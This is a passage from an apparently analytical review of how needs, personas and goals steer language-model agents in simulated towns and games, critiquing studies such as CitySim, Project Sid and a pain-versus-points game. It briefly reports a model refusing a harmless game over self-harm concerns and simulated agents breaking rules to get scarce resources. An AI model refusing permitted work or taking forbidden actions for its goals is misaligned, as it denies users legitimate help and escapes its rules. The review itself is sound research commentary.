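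The model and the volunteers nearly always agreed on eating, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.97. The scores were lower for energy (0.86), social contact (0.74), health (0.69) and fun (0.66). The model labelled 49 activities (34 per cent) as improving the character's health, while the volunteers labelled 7 (4.9 per cent). Much of the gap came from John's work, because the model counted handing out medicine to customers as good for John's own health. It also labelled some routine work as fun, such as getting feedback from a professor, and labelled organising a shop counter as social contact even though nobody else was mentioned.

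The paper doesn't say outright which labels went into the time measure, but they were almost certainly the model's. The volunteers labelled only one day in one of the three worlds, and the experiment required labels for every day in all three. The reported 11 hours of enjoyment on a normal day is also closer to the model's labels than to the volunteers'. For the day that the volunteers labelled, the model's labels amount to eight hours of enjoyment per character, and the volunteers' to less than two.

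The judge may have made different mistakes in the two conditions, so we can't assume that they partly cancel out in the comparison. The judge reads a description of the activity, which a model wrote after reading that the character was extremely unwell. It could answer yes to "work on the composition at a gentle pace to recover" and no to "work on the composition", although Eddy sits at the same desk in both cases. The judge would then have recorded a change of action when the need had changed only the wording. The paper doesn't show how often this happened. Counting visits to a doctor or hours in bed, which the simulated world records as places and objects, would have avoided the problem.

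The judge's errors also affect the simulation itself, because the same labels raise the need values. An extremely bored character who goes to work as usual gains a point of fun for each quarter-hour that the judge labels enjoyable, so the boredom may be gone within an hour or so even if the character never changes its plans. The small effects of boredom and loneliness may therefore be due as much to the judge labeling activities as satisfying too readily as to these needs having little influence on behavior.

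The labels for hunger are sound, so the main weakness of that result is the lack of repeated runs. The health result is weak because of its labels. The tiredness result may be the clearest, since its labels are fairly reliable and the mean increase in rest probably isn't due to chance, although Sheldon and Penny rested less when they started exhausted.

### Four degrees of closeness

The needs test compares only zero and the normal setting. The program has four phrases for hunger, but Wang and colleagues don't report how characters behave when they start the day at 1, 2 or 3. Their only test with several levels varies how close two characters feel to each other. The program keeps a closeness score for each relationship and describes it as distant, rather close, close or very close. The researchers set every pair of characters in a world to the same level and counted the turns in the first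 five conversations.

In the *Friends* world, conversations averaged 6.8 turns between distant characters, 7.8 between rather close ones, 8.2 between close ones and 7.2 between very close ones. The averages also rose and then fell in the other two worlds, though for the Lins they peaked at "rather close". After each turn, the model decides whether the other character replies, so conversation length reflects a series of recorded choices. Wang and colleagues think the pattern resembles human behavior, since people who are very close have less need for polite talk. But each average covers only about five conversations, so a few long ones could produce the same curve. The program also limits conversations to ten turns, and the *Big Bang Theory* average peaked at 9.8, which leaves the highest levels little room to differ.

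In the emotion tests, unlike the needs test, the researchers held the starting state fixed all day, because a character who woke up sad could be neutral again after washing. Over 72 quarter-hours, characters kept angry did 15 more activities expressing anger, and some went for a run. The model judge labelled these activities too, so wording may again account for part of the difference. Holding a need fixed would also make a better graded test. The experimenter could hold fullness at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in separate runs and measure how long a character waits before its first meal.

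### Desires with a target

In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use desires to choose an agent's activities, not only to interrupt a plan. No user gives their agent, D2A, a task. The model proposes activities and selects among them to satisfy 11 desires, each scored from 0 to 10. Each desire also has a target value that depends on the character's traits and how strong each one is. For example, a very sociable character could have a target of 9 for company and a slightly sociable one a target of 6. If both score 5, the very sociable character is further from its target.

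A target links persona to need by letting the persona text determine how much of something is enough. In Humanoid Agents, by contrast, every character gets lonely at the same rate and at the same threshold. Its designers acknowledge the uniform rate as a limitation.

The researchers compared D2A with other language-model agents that did not see the desire states. Any advantage D2A had in meeting the desires is therefore hard to interpret, because an agent that can't tell which desire has run low can't attend to it. The comparison shows that information about desires helps an agent satisfy them, but it is weaker evidence of whether an agent given a stated desire behaves differently from one given other text of equal length and detail.

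Their removal test addresses that question more directly. When they removed the verbal description of the desires but kept the rest of the system, the agent fulfilled its desires more slowly. The description therefore seems to influence which activities the agent chooses. The paper gives no standard deviation for this result, so it is hard to compare the slowdown with the usual variation between runs.

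More surprisingly, the agent responded less to its current desires when the researchers gave it a plan of several steps. A schedule made at eight o'clock reflects the agent's desires at that time, so an agent following it at noon has less chance to act on hunger that has grown since. This fits the design of Humanoid Agents, which has to prompt the model explicitly to decide whether a need should override the plan. The same stated need may therefore steer an agent that chooses one activity at a time but hardly affect one that follows a schedule.

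Later systems have mostly added more psychology to how agents choose actions. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, a 2026 paper, mentions one system that checks actions with a component trained on human data and another that models how much an agent cares about others' outcomes. In *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025) let the emotions of simulated delivery riders shift their desires for income, health and rank. However, they compare whole architectures and never vary the strength of a desire by itself.

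### Points against pain

Tests with many levels and many repetitions are found only outside the simulated-town studies. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowing their design from research on animals. In one experiment they describe, hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs left poor shells at an average of 15 volts and good ones at 17.7, which suggests that they weighed the shock against the quality of the shell.

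The version for language models is a game in one prompt. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, and the prompt says its goal is to maximise points. The prompt also says that choosing 3 brings a momentary feeling of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. A model that only maximises points should always choose 3, while one that avoids the pain should choose 2, since 1 gives fewer points and avoids no more pain.

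Keeling and colleagues ran the game 50 times at each level with each of nine models, all since replaced by newer ones. In a control without pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model still chose 3 when the prompt threatened pain.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
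| GPT-4o | 96 | 100 | 40 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 98 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 86 | 24 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 88 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three models switch from mostly taking points to mostly avoiding pain as the stated pain level rises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o switch between levels 2 and 3, and Command R+ between 5 and 6. Llama 3.1 405b becomes more cautious near the top of the scale but still takes the points in most runs at level 10. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 give up the third point to avoid any pain at all. The ninth model, the small Llama 3.1 8b, chooses option 3 in 4 to 22 per cent of runs and often picks option 1, which it has no reason to choose, so it probably cannot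 handle the more complicated game.

To measure how steeply the choices change, Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × intensity

Here p is the probability of choosing 3, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. For Command R+, β₁ is −1.46, so each extra point of pain multiplies the odds by about 0.23. If the chance of choosing 3 starts at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, one more point of pain lowers the odds to about 2 to 1 and the chance to 67 per cent. The multiplier is 0.42 for Llama 3.1 405b, so its odds fall more gradually, and 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose odds fall almost abruptly. p crosses one half at a pain level of −β₀/β₁.

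A steep curve means that the response changes with intensity only over a narrow range. Pain at levels 1 and 2 had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice, and from level 4 upwards more pain could hardly add to the effect. The model may still give level 9 more weight than level 4, because the game always offers one point for accepting the pain, and a person who refuses moderate pain for one point will refuse severe pain too. To find out, an experimenter would have to raise the number of points until the model accepts the pain again, as the crab researchers did by offering better shells.

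### When the numbers become words

A second version of the game is more informative about simulated characters, because their needs are also stated in words. Instead of giving a number, the prompt called the pain extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense or excruciating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved much as before, and its choice switched when the pain rose from mild to moderate. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 still avoided the pain in nearly every run. Several other models behaved differently than they had with numbers, some drastically.

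GPT-4o had accepted pain of level 1 in 48 of 50 runs, but it avoided "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50. Llama 3.1 405b, which had shown some caution about high numbers, took the points in every run, even when the pain was "excruciating". Command R+ switched to avoiding pain at "very intense" and still avoided it at "extremely intense", but it took the points in 49 of 50 runs when the pain was "excruciating".

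Keeling and colleagues suggest that the models did not register the intended ranking of the intensity words. Claude 3 Opus's results are consistent with this, as it refused to play in 38 of 50 runs when the pain was "extremely intense" but in only 4 when it was "excruciating". The refusals quoted in the paper mention self-harm, so a safety response to particular phrases may also be involved.

The researchers repeated both versions using pleasure, this time attached to option 2. GPT-4o again changed its choice with the intensity. It took the points in nearly every run up to level 4, but chose the pleasure in 60 per cent of runs at level 5 and in more than 80 per cent from level 7 on. Command R+ showed the same trend less consistently, choosing the pleasure in 58 per cent of runs at level 1, 24 per cent at level 2 and 100 per cent at level 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave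 up a point for pleasure in 900 runs each. When the intensity was described in words, GPT-4o chose "extremely intense" pleasure every time but "exhilarating" pleasure, which was meant to be the strongest, in fewer than half of the runs.

The regressions for pleasure need careful reading because they count everything except option 3 as a response to the pleasure. Claude 3 Opus shows a significant trend on both scales, with a slope about as steep as GPT-4o's on the verbal one, but it chose the pleasure only once in 900 runs. The verbal trend comes almost entirely from refusals. The model refused in all 50 runs when the pleasure was extremely intense, and in some refusals it objected to simulating addictive behaviour. The numeric trend comes mostly from option 1, which brings fewer points and no pleasure. The stated intensity therefore changed the model's behaviour without moving it towards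 the pleasure.

### What a threshold says about a simulated need

The game has an advantage over the simulated days because the response is a single digit that no judge has to interpret. It also forces a trade-off between the feeling and a goal, which the plan question in Humanoid Agents doesn't do. But the game's prompt describes pain as a future consequence of an option for "you", whereas John Lin's hunger is a character's present state. A model could be sensitive to the size of announced penalties and still ignore a character's hunger, or act on the hunger and ignore the penalties.

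The design also leaves unclear whether the models respond to the stated pain or only to the number attached to it. The control removes the pain entirely, so no condition attaches a number to something neutral, such as a flash of green light with a brightness of 8. A model that treats any high number after the word "however" as a warning would show a similar curve. The results for pleasure count against the simplest version of this idea, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reacted to numbers for pain but not to the same numbers for pleasure. The question is harder to settle for GPT-4o, which reacted to both.

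Keeling and colleagues attribute many of the flat responses to training. Developers train models to be harmless, which could make them avoid any option that mentions pain, and to be helpful, which could make the user's stated goal of points outweigh a promised pleasure. If so, a flat response would not show that a model is insensitive to intensity, because a stronger trained rule could be masking the sensitivity. Where choices do change with intensity, the researchers conclude that some models represent in fine detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. They leave open whether this representation motivates the model itself, and their interpretation allows for role-play, since a model may use what it knows about human motives when a task requires imitating them.

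Humanoid Agents uses the same kind of verbal scale for hunger and assumes that stronger phrases have a stronger effect on the model. That did not hold for Command R+ and Claude 3 Opus at the top of Keeling and colleagues' scale. The published hunger test covers only the lowest value of fullness, so it can't rule out that some model sends a very hungry character to the kitchen sooner than an extremely hungry one. Before running a whole simulated town, a designer could check this by giving the model one fixed choice between work and food and repeating it 50 times with each phrase.

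## Removing the needs or persona module from a simulation

A graded test changes one phrase in an agent's prompt. Other researchers have deleted a whole *module*, the part of the program that manages an agent's needs, persona, goals or memories and passes them to the model. Deleting a needs module removes the hunger phrase, the number it is based on, the rule that lowers that number during the day, and often an extra model call to check whether the plan should change. If the agent then behaves differently, any of these removals could be the cause.

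The result also depends on how researchers score the simulations with and without the module. Some have people or models rate how believable the agents are. Others count the agents' actions or compare their movements with those of real people, and these measures sometimes contradict the ratings.

### Smallville without its memories

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of the two-day run to find out which parts of the Smallville architecture mattered. The 25 questions covered the characters' self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. Examples include what the character will be doing at ten the next morning and what it would do if its breakfast were burning. The characters answered under four versions of the architecture, each with access to different parts of the memory stream. Crowdworkers wrote a fifth set of answers after watching a replay of one character's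 life and looking through its memories.

Then 100 evaluators each watched a replay of one character and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which Xbox Live uses to rate players.

| Who answered | Available memories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | Observations, plans, reflections | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | Observations, plans | 26.88 |
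| Without reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | Replay and memory stream | 22.95 |
| Without observation, reflection or planning | None | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memories. If Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's default settings, the full architecture would rank above the version without reflection about 69 per cent of the time, and above the version without memories about 93 per cent of the time. They also report an effect size of eight standard deviations for the larger gap. That figure is misleading, because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a score and shrinks as more rankings are added.

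None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the persona. The three versions with access to observations probably kept the seed description, since it is part of the memory stream. The version with no access to the stream should have lost it, along with everything the character had experienced since. But Park and colleagues don't specify whether the agent summary, which includes the character's traits, stayed in the interview prompt. This version scored lowest, but it may have had either no persona or a persona without memories.

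The crowdworkers' score is a reason to be cautious about the believability measure. Evaluators found the crowdworkers' answers less believable than those of two versions with parts missing. The researchers meant the crowdworkers as a basic standard, not as the best that people can do. Even so, something other than human authorship, such as fluency or detail, can evidently make an answer more believable.

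### Four needs in a simulated Tokyo

Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *CitySim*, removed needs and persona separately. Their simulator places 1,000 agents in the Tokyo area and runs them on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for hunger, energy, safety and social connection, where a high score means that the need is satisfied. The model sets the scores in the morning, and the program then lowers each one steadily:

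s(t) = max(0, s(t − Δt) − α × Δt)

Here α is the rate at which that need grows and Δt is the time since the last update. The thresholds are 0.3 for hunger and energy and 0.2 for safety and social connection. When several scores have reached their thresholds, the program picks one *dominant need*, giving priority to hunger, then safety, then energy, then social connection.

Suppose an office worker starts the day with a hunger score of 0.6, which falls by 0.1 an hour (invented numbers). After three hours the score reaches the hunger threshold of 0.3, and hunger becomes her dominant need, even if her social score is already down to 0.05. The program writes the dominant need as plain text into her persona module and may interrupt her plan. After she eats, the model estimates her scores again.

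Needs also influence how the agent spends its free time. The program schedules sleep and work first, then meals and errands, and leaves the rest of the day empty. When the agent reaches an empty block, the program prompts the model to propose three activities, estimate the agent's desires after each one, and choose the most satisfying.

The persona module holds the agent's demographic details, home and workplace, personality traits, habits and preferences. Of three other modules, one stores the agent's beliefs about places it has visited, one builds the day plan in stages, and one revises the agent's long-term goals. Bougie and Watanabe removed each of the five modules in turn. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as the one that ran the agents, then rated the outputs for human-likeness from 1 to 5.

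| Version | Activities | Dialogue | Mobility | Reactions to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CitySim | 4.37 ± 0.18 | 4.23 ± 0.04 | 4.14 ± 0.15 | 4.09 ± 0.16 |
| Without beliefs | 3.85 ± 0.22 | 3.92 ± 0.08 | 3.75 ± 0.18 | 3.60 ± 0.21 |
| Without staged planning | 3.72 ± 0.17 | 3.85 ± 0.06 | 3.80 ± 0.17 | 3.65 ± 0.16 |
| Without long-term goals | 3.80 ± 0.19 | 3.95 ± 0.07 | 3.88 ± 0.14 | 3.70 ± 0.18 |
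| Without needs | 3.55 ± 0.21 | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 3.73 ± 0.16 | 3.50 ± 0.20 |
| Without persona | 3.60 ± 0.20 | 3.60 ± 0.10 | 3.72 ± 0.17 | 3.58 ± 0.17 |

Removing the needs module caused the largest drop for activities (0.82 points) and for reactions to events (0.59). Bougie and Watanabe explain that agents without needs can't interrupt or reorder their plans, so they follow rigid routines and miss chances to eat or rest. This explanation is plausible given the design, but they report no count of missed meals or interrupted plans.

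The needs module's lead over the persona module is also tiny. Removing the persona lowered the two scores by 0.77 and 0.51, which differs from the effect of removing the needs module by only 0.05 and 0.08 points, well within the spread of the scores. It isn't clear what that spread describes. If GPT-4o gave whole-number ratings, individual ratings averaging 4.23 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.42, but the table gives 0.04. The figures must then describe averages over runs or batches, and we can't calculate how certain the ranking is without knowing how many there were.

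Needs and persona differ most clearly in dialogue, where removing the persona lowered the score by 0.63 points and removing the needs lowered it by 0.41. This fits the idea that persona text affects how agents talk more than what they do. But the two removals may overlap, because the program writes the agent's dominant need into the persona module. Deleting that module may therefore also remove a need such as hunger from the model's prompt.

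Removing the needs module may also have damaged the program in ways unrelated to motives. In the same paper, the Smallville design, which also has no needs module, scored 3.96 for dialogue. CitySim without needs scored 3.82, although it still had beliefs about places and long-term goals. A likely reason is that other parts of CitySim use needs as input and work poorly without them. The goal module, for instance, uses the share of the day in which an agent's needs were met.

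### What a believability score measures

Bougie and Watanabe acknowledge that using GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o-mini is circular, because models tend to favour text in their own style. This preference would distort the comparison only if removing a module changed the style of the output. Otherwise, it would raise all the scores equally.

A needs module could easily lead an agent to mention a need without changing its action, as with the activity labels in Humanoid Agents. A judge that rates an action as more human when a reason comes with it would then give a higher rating for the wording alone. When Bougie and Watanabe compared whole systems head to head, they first had another model rewrite all the outputs in a common format. They don't mention this step for the tests in which they removed modules.

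Every removal in CitySim lowered every score, which might mean only that the judge gave richer output higher scores. *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of agents with emotions, had more mixed results with a judge from a different developer than the agents' model. Its program stores an emotion as three numbers and turns them into words. Disconnecting emotions from memory and text generation lowered the rating for continuity by 1.72 points. Keeping them connected but giving the model only the raw numbers lowered it by 1.94, so the numbers were of little use without the words. Ratings for empathy and for following social rules rose whenever a component was missing, so this judge did not always score the more complex system higher.

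Believability scores don't measure decisions, even when the judge is perfect. Suppose Mara, the bicycle mechanic, eats bread in 100 runs that describe her as hungry and takes a nap in 100 runs that describe her as tired. Both actions are believable, so both sets of runs could score 4.2, even though the sentence describing her need changed her action every time. If she instead ate in all 200 runs but gave a convincing reason only when the prompt mentioned hunger, the scores would differ even though her action stayed the same.

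A drop in believability shows that removing the module changed something the judge noticed and disliked. That may be enough for a game designer who wants lifelike characters, but a researcher who wants to know whether hunger makes agents go to lunch has to record when and where they eat.

### Removals that count actions

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) measures how removing a simulated guilt state changes what agents do. The researchers call this state cortisol, after the stress hormone. Agents in the simulation can take forbidden actions to obtain resources. When resources were scarce, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transgression rate of 0.16 with the guilt state and 0.64 without it. The study reports the same pattern for its other scenarios and for a second model. This is better evidence of steering than a change in a human-likeness score, because no judge has to decide whether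 a forbidden action looks natural. However, the whole guilt mechanism was removed at once, so we can't tell which part of it held the agents back.

Measuring a module's effect by counting actions in a long simulation requires separate runs, which drift apart. *E2SIM* (2026) saves the simulation on day 60 and continues it for 14 days, once with the full system and once with each of three parts removed, so that all versions share the same first 60 days. But one continuation per version is too few to measure how much identical runs drift apart, and any goals that characters formed before day 60 can keep guiding them after the program stops creating new ones.

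One of the parts removed was a random draw that selects among possible outcomes. Without it, the share of actions that didn't turn out as stated fell from 49 to 19 per cent, and exact repetition of actions rose from 2 to 8 per cent. The drop fits the model's tendency to choose favourable outcomes in earlier runs. In the full system, about half of the characters' actions didn't turn out as stated, so a record of their intentions would be a poor guide to what happened.

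Researchers also use removal tests to check claims of *emergence*, which is group behaviour that nobody programmed. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) proposes identifying the module that could produce the behaviour by design, switching it off with everything else fixed, and reporting the behaviour as an artifact if it disappears. The protocol has so far had only a simulated trial. By this standard, a lunchtime crowd that disappears when the needs module is switched off is an artifact, though its disappearance would still be good evidence that the module steers the agents.

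### Motivation and a week of movement in Beijing

The strongest published case for a needs module is *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, by Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025). They built a motivation module based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, then removed it and compared the simulation without it to the recorded movements of 159 people in Beijing over seven days.

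In this system a high value means a strong need, the opposite of CitySim. The program updates hunger and fatigue with a formula:

N(t) = min(N_max, N(t − 1) + increase − amount satisfied)

For safety and social belonging, the program prompts the model to estimate how recent events have changed the need. Once a need is active, the model lists possible actions and scores each one on the agent's attitude to it, how socially acceptable it is and how feasible it seems. The program adds up the weighted scores for each action and selects the action with the highest total. A hungry agent might choose between cooking at home, ordering food and going to a restaurant.

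The table shows how far each version was from the real data.

| Measure | Error with motivation | Error without motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of movement | 0.023 | 0.371 |
| Places visited per day | 0.038 | 0.433 |
| Number of intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.171 |
| Sequence of intentions | 0.094 | 0.392 |

Removing motivation multiplied the errors by about 16, 11, 2 and 4. Yan and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 3.2 times for all their removals in the abstract, and up to 10 times for mobility in the introduction. The effect is large by any of these figures. The radius and the number of places come from recorded movements, and only the agents with motivation moved much as the people of Beijing did, so the removal must have changed where agents went.

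It is harder to establish why removing the motivation module made movement less realistic. The planning step starts from an active need, and Yan and colleagues don't explain what it starts from without the module. An agent with no source of goals might wander regardless of which theory of motivation the designers had chosen. They also report no repeated runs for this comparison. A better control would keep the module but shuffle its output, so that prompts mention hunger at times unrelated to the agent's last meal. If movement became just as unrealistic, that would show that the content of the need matters, not only having some goal.

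Another of their removals shows that the same need can lead to different trips, depending on the process that turns it into a plan. Using check-in data from New York, they gave two sets of agents the same level of social need and removed the planning module from one. Agents without planning made 23.3 per cent of their trips for social visits, with a median distance of 8.06 kilometres. With planning, the figures were 12.3 per cent and 3.44 kilometres. In the real data, they were 15.4 per cent and 5.02 kilometres.

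### Hungry agents in the wrong places

Yan and colleagues ran their tests on AgentSociety, an open-source platform for simulating large populations of language-model agents. CitySim extends AgentSociety and tracks the same four needs. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) compared both simulators with movement records from Greater Paris and Shanghai. CitySim's code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from its published description. They ran each simulator three times per city with about 500 agents, using Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

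Santos and colleagues found a flaw in AgentSociety while tracing the agents' movements. The model writes a plan that suits the agent's dominant need, and a separate module picks the destination. When a need prompted the trip, that module could choose any place on the map, including distant places and places unrelated to the need, so a hungry agent could end up somewhere without food. On the original map of Greater Paris, 57 per cent of the 223,149 listed places were benches, bicycle parking, waste baskets, recycling points or post boxes.

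Hunger steered the decision to make the trip but didn't constrain the destination. The mistake was easy to miss because the plan would have looked like a sensible response to hunger, and the original program didn't record which places agents visited or what kind they were. Santos and colleagues added these records and corrected the flaw in their version of CitySim.

They measured errors with the Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, this is calculated by sorting the values in each group, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. If three real trips cover 1, 2 and 6 kilometres and three simulated trips cover 2, 5 and 20, the differences are 1, 3 and 14, so the error is 6 kilometres. Dwell time is how long someone stays in one place before moving on.

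| City and source | Trip-length error (km) | Dwell-time error (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, AgentSociety | 14.83 ± 0.35 | 3.96 ± 0.12 |
| Paris, rebuilt CitySim | 7.53 ± 1.67 | 30.24 ± 29.63 |
| Shanghai, AgentSociety | 8.73 ± 0.48 | 4.79 ± 0.37 |
| Shanghai, rebuilt CitySim | 3.97 ± 0.11 | 36.39 ± 4.91 |
| Shanghai, second sample of real people | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from a *reference sample* of 500 other Shanghai residents. It shows how much two groups of real people differ by chance. Both simulators differed from the real residents by many times that amount. In Paris, too few residents met the selection criteria to form a second group.

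The reference sample also helps identify unreliable measures. Santos and colleagues compared the flows of people between small areas, where a score of 1 means complete agreement. At medium resolution, AgentSociety scored 0.046 in Shanghai, but the reference sample, a second group of real residents, scored only 0.092. A sample of 500 people is probably too small for that comparison. The reference sample also cannot reveal errors from comparing hourly phone records with a simulator's logs, because both groups of residents come from the same phone records.

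The rebuilt CitySim roughly halved the trip-length error in both cities. Santos and colleagues credit the corrected choice of destinations, but CitySim also differs from AgentSociety in its planning, memory and personas. They don't report running AgentSociety with only the correction, which would separate these effects. They also identify causes unrelated to needs, including simplified travel times for cars.

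These results fit poorly with those reported by the simulators' designers. Bougie and Watanabe found that CitySim closely matched a survey of how Japanese people spend their time and a private dataset of trips per hour. This may be partly because agents can choose realistic activities but do them in the wrong places. In Paris, AgentSociety's mix of activities, such as work, leisure and shopping, was close to the real one despite its large errors in distance. The rebuilt CitySim may also differ from the original, and it ran on a different model in different cities.

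### Hobbies that kept agents at home

CitySim's shorter trips came with much longer stays. In Shanghai, the dwell-time error rose from about 5 hours to 36. The average rise in Paris was similar, but the three runs varied so widely that the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Santos and colleagues attribute the longer stays to CitySim's added goals and hobbies and its more complex prompts for choosing a place. An agent interested in birds might search the map for a bird-spotting site when the map lists only parks. Decisions then took longer, and agents spent more time at home. If this is right, the hobby did affect the agent's behaviour, but mainly by keeping it at home longer. This is a conjecture, because they didn't run the rebuilt CitySim without its goals and hobbies.

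When Bougie and Watanabe removed long-term goals from their agents, every human-likeness score fell. They write that dialogue and mobility fell most, but their table shows the smallest losses in those two scores. Goals could well make an agent's day more convincing to read about but its movements less realistic. A judge who reads that an agent plans to go birdwatching has no reason to check whether the map contains a suitable place.

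### Generic personas and mobility profiles

Santos and colleagues sorted real and simulated residents into *Scouters*, who often explore new places, *Routiners*, who mostly return to familiar ones, and *Regulars*, who fall in between. Their Paris sample contained 15 per cent Scouters, 48 per cent Regulars and 37 per cent Routiners. The simulators AgentSociety and CitySim produced a fairly similar mix in Paris without any instruction about exploring, with divergences of 0.13 and 0.09 respectively, where 0 means identical proportions.

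The group counts overstate how varied the agents' characters were, because part of the variety came from failed searches. In some Shanghai runs, agents repeatedly searched for types of places that were unavailable or too specific, and their erratic movements made them look like Scouters. Most runs also included a few Routiners who had hardly left home.

Santos and colleagues recommend *profile-aware initialisation*, which gives each agent an explicit tendency to explore or return, instead of relying on generic persona details such as age and occupation. In their introduction, they claim to show that generic personas can't produce realistic diversity by themselves, but in the abstract they say only that such diversity may require explicit profiles. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim, because they never tested agents with explicit profiles. They also ran no agents without personas,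 so their comparison can't show how much the generic details contributed.

Explicit profiles would make agents' movement easier to control but harder to interpret. If a profile gives only an occupation, the model has to infer how such a person gets around. A line such as "rarely tries new places" already describes the behaviour, so an agent that keeps to its usual café may be realistic but is doing little more than following an instruction.

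## Exchanging or removing an assigned goal

A need or trait, such as "Mara is very hungry" or "Mara is patient", leaves the model to work out what the character should do. A goal such as "Mara wants ten bicycles repaired by Friday" names an outcome, so an observer can check on Friday whether she reached it. It also reads much like an order, and a model that has learned to follow requests may carry it out, so it is unsurprising when agents with different goals behave differently. Cases where an agent takes steps that the goal text doesn't mention, or breaks a rule to reach the goal, are more informative.

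Some research on models' internals supports the comparison with an order. The prompts in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) list several sub-tasks, some of them already finished. Certain attention heads, components that let a model read earlier parts of its text, return to the list to find the next sub-task. Changing what those heads read also changed the model's next step. However, a task list is much clearer than a character's ambition. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent crossing a simulated grid also responded to cues that looked like goals but had nothing to do with its task. Replacing parts of its internal activity did not reliably change its behaviour.

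### Three villages with different aims

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera, describes an early experiment in swapping the goal given to agents in a simulated society. Altera put groups of 30 agents into a Minecraft village for 20 minutes at a time. All agents had the same traits and memories of where to find farmland, animals, wood and ore. Only the communal goal differed, and each version began with surviving together and then named a kind of society.

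| Village | Society named in the aim | Roles that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | An efficient community | Farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers, blacksmiths |
| Martial | Military, with advanced technology and strong defences | Scouts and strategists, found only here |
| Artistic | Thriving culture, architecture and art | Curators and collectors, found only here |

Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program gave the model the communal aim, the agent's traits, a summary of what the other agents were doing and the agent's current subgoal. It asked for one subgoal aligned with the aim, and told the model to keep the current one unless the agent had achieved it. The subgoal then fed into the agent's intentions, which the program translated into Minecraft actions. After the run, GPT-4o inferred a role from each set of five successive subgoals.

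The roles therefore label the agents' stated intentions. A model that has to produce subgoals in line with "artistic village" will write about art, and a second model that reads those subgoals will label some agents as curators. The table would look the same if the agents in both villages had spent their 20 minutes doing identical things. The roles also overlap. Altera's example of an explorer is an agent that gathers unusual resources for the village museum, and Altera acknowledges that this agent could equally count as a curator.

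Altera also recorded actions, which are better evidence. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared the ground, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences. Most actions were performed mainly by one role, so the subgoals affected what agents did in the game. But Altera compared actions between roles, not between villages. It also rescaled the counts both within each role and across roles, which keeps rare actions visible but could make picking a few flowers look as important as a lot of digging. The report is unclear about whether the counts come from three simulations or one. To show that the aim steered the villages, Altera would have to report how many fences and weapons each village made and how many flowers it picked.

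Another comparison kept the ordinary aim but removed the module that tells agents about each other. Agents then switched roles often and mostly chose similar ones. Altera measured the variety of roles with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents in role i. In an invented example using base-2 logarithms, 30 agents spread evenly over six roles give an entropy of about 2.6, while 27 farmers and 3 miners give about 0.5. Entropy was lower without the module. A shared aim alone doesn't divide the labour, because agents with identical traits have little reason to choose different roles until their prompts show that somebody is already farming. Altera didn't run a village without an aim, so we don't know what the agents would have done with only their traits and memories.

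### From a campaigner's persona to a tax payment

Another experiment in *Project Sid* measures more directly how replacing text affects actions. Twenty-five agents lived under a written constitution that set a 20 per cent tax. At each of five collections, they had 20 seconds to put part of their possessions into a community chest, and on average they contributed about 20 per cent. Halfway through the run, the program replaced the constitution with a version the agents had amended by vote.

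Three more agents campaigned for or against taxation. In one run where they opposed it, the new constitution lowered the tax rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell from 20 to 9 per cent. Payments rose when the campaigners favoured taxes. When Altera let the agents vote but kept the old constitution in force, payments stayed about the same. Each condition had four runs, and the deposits could be measured without a judge interpreting them.

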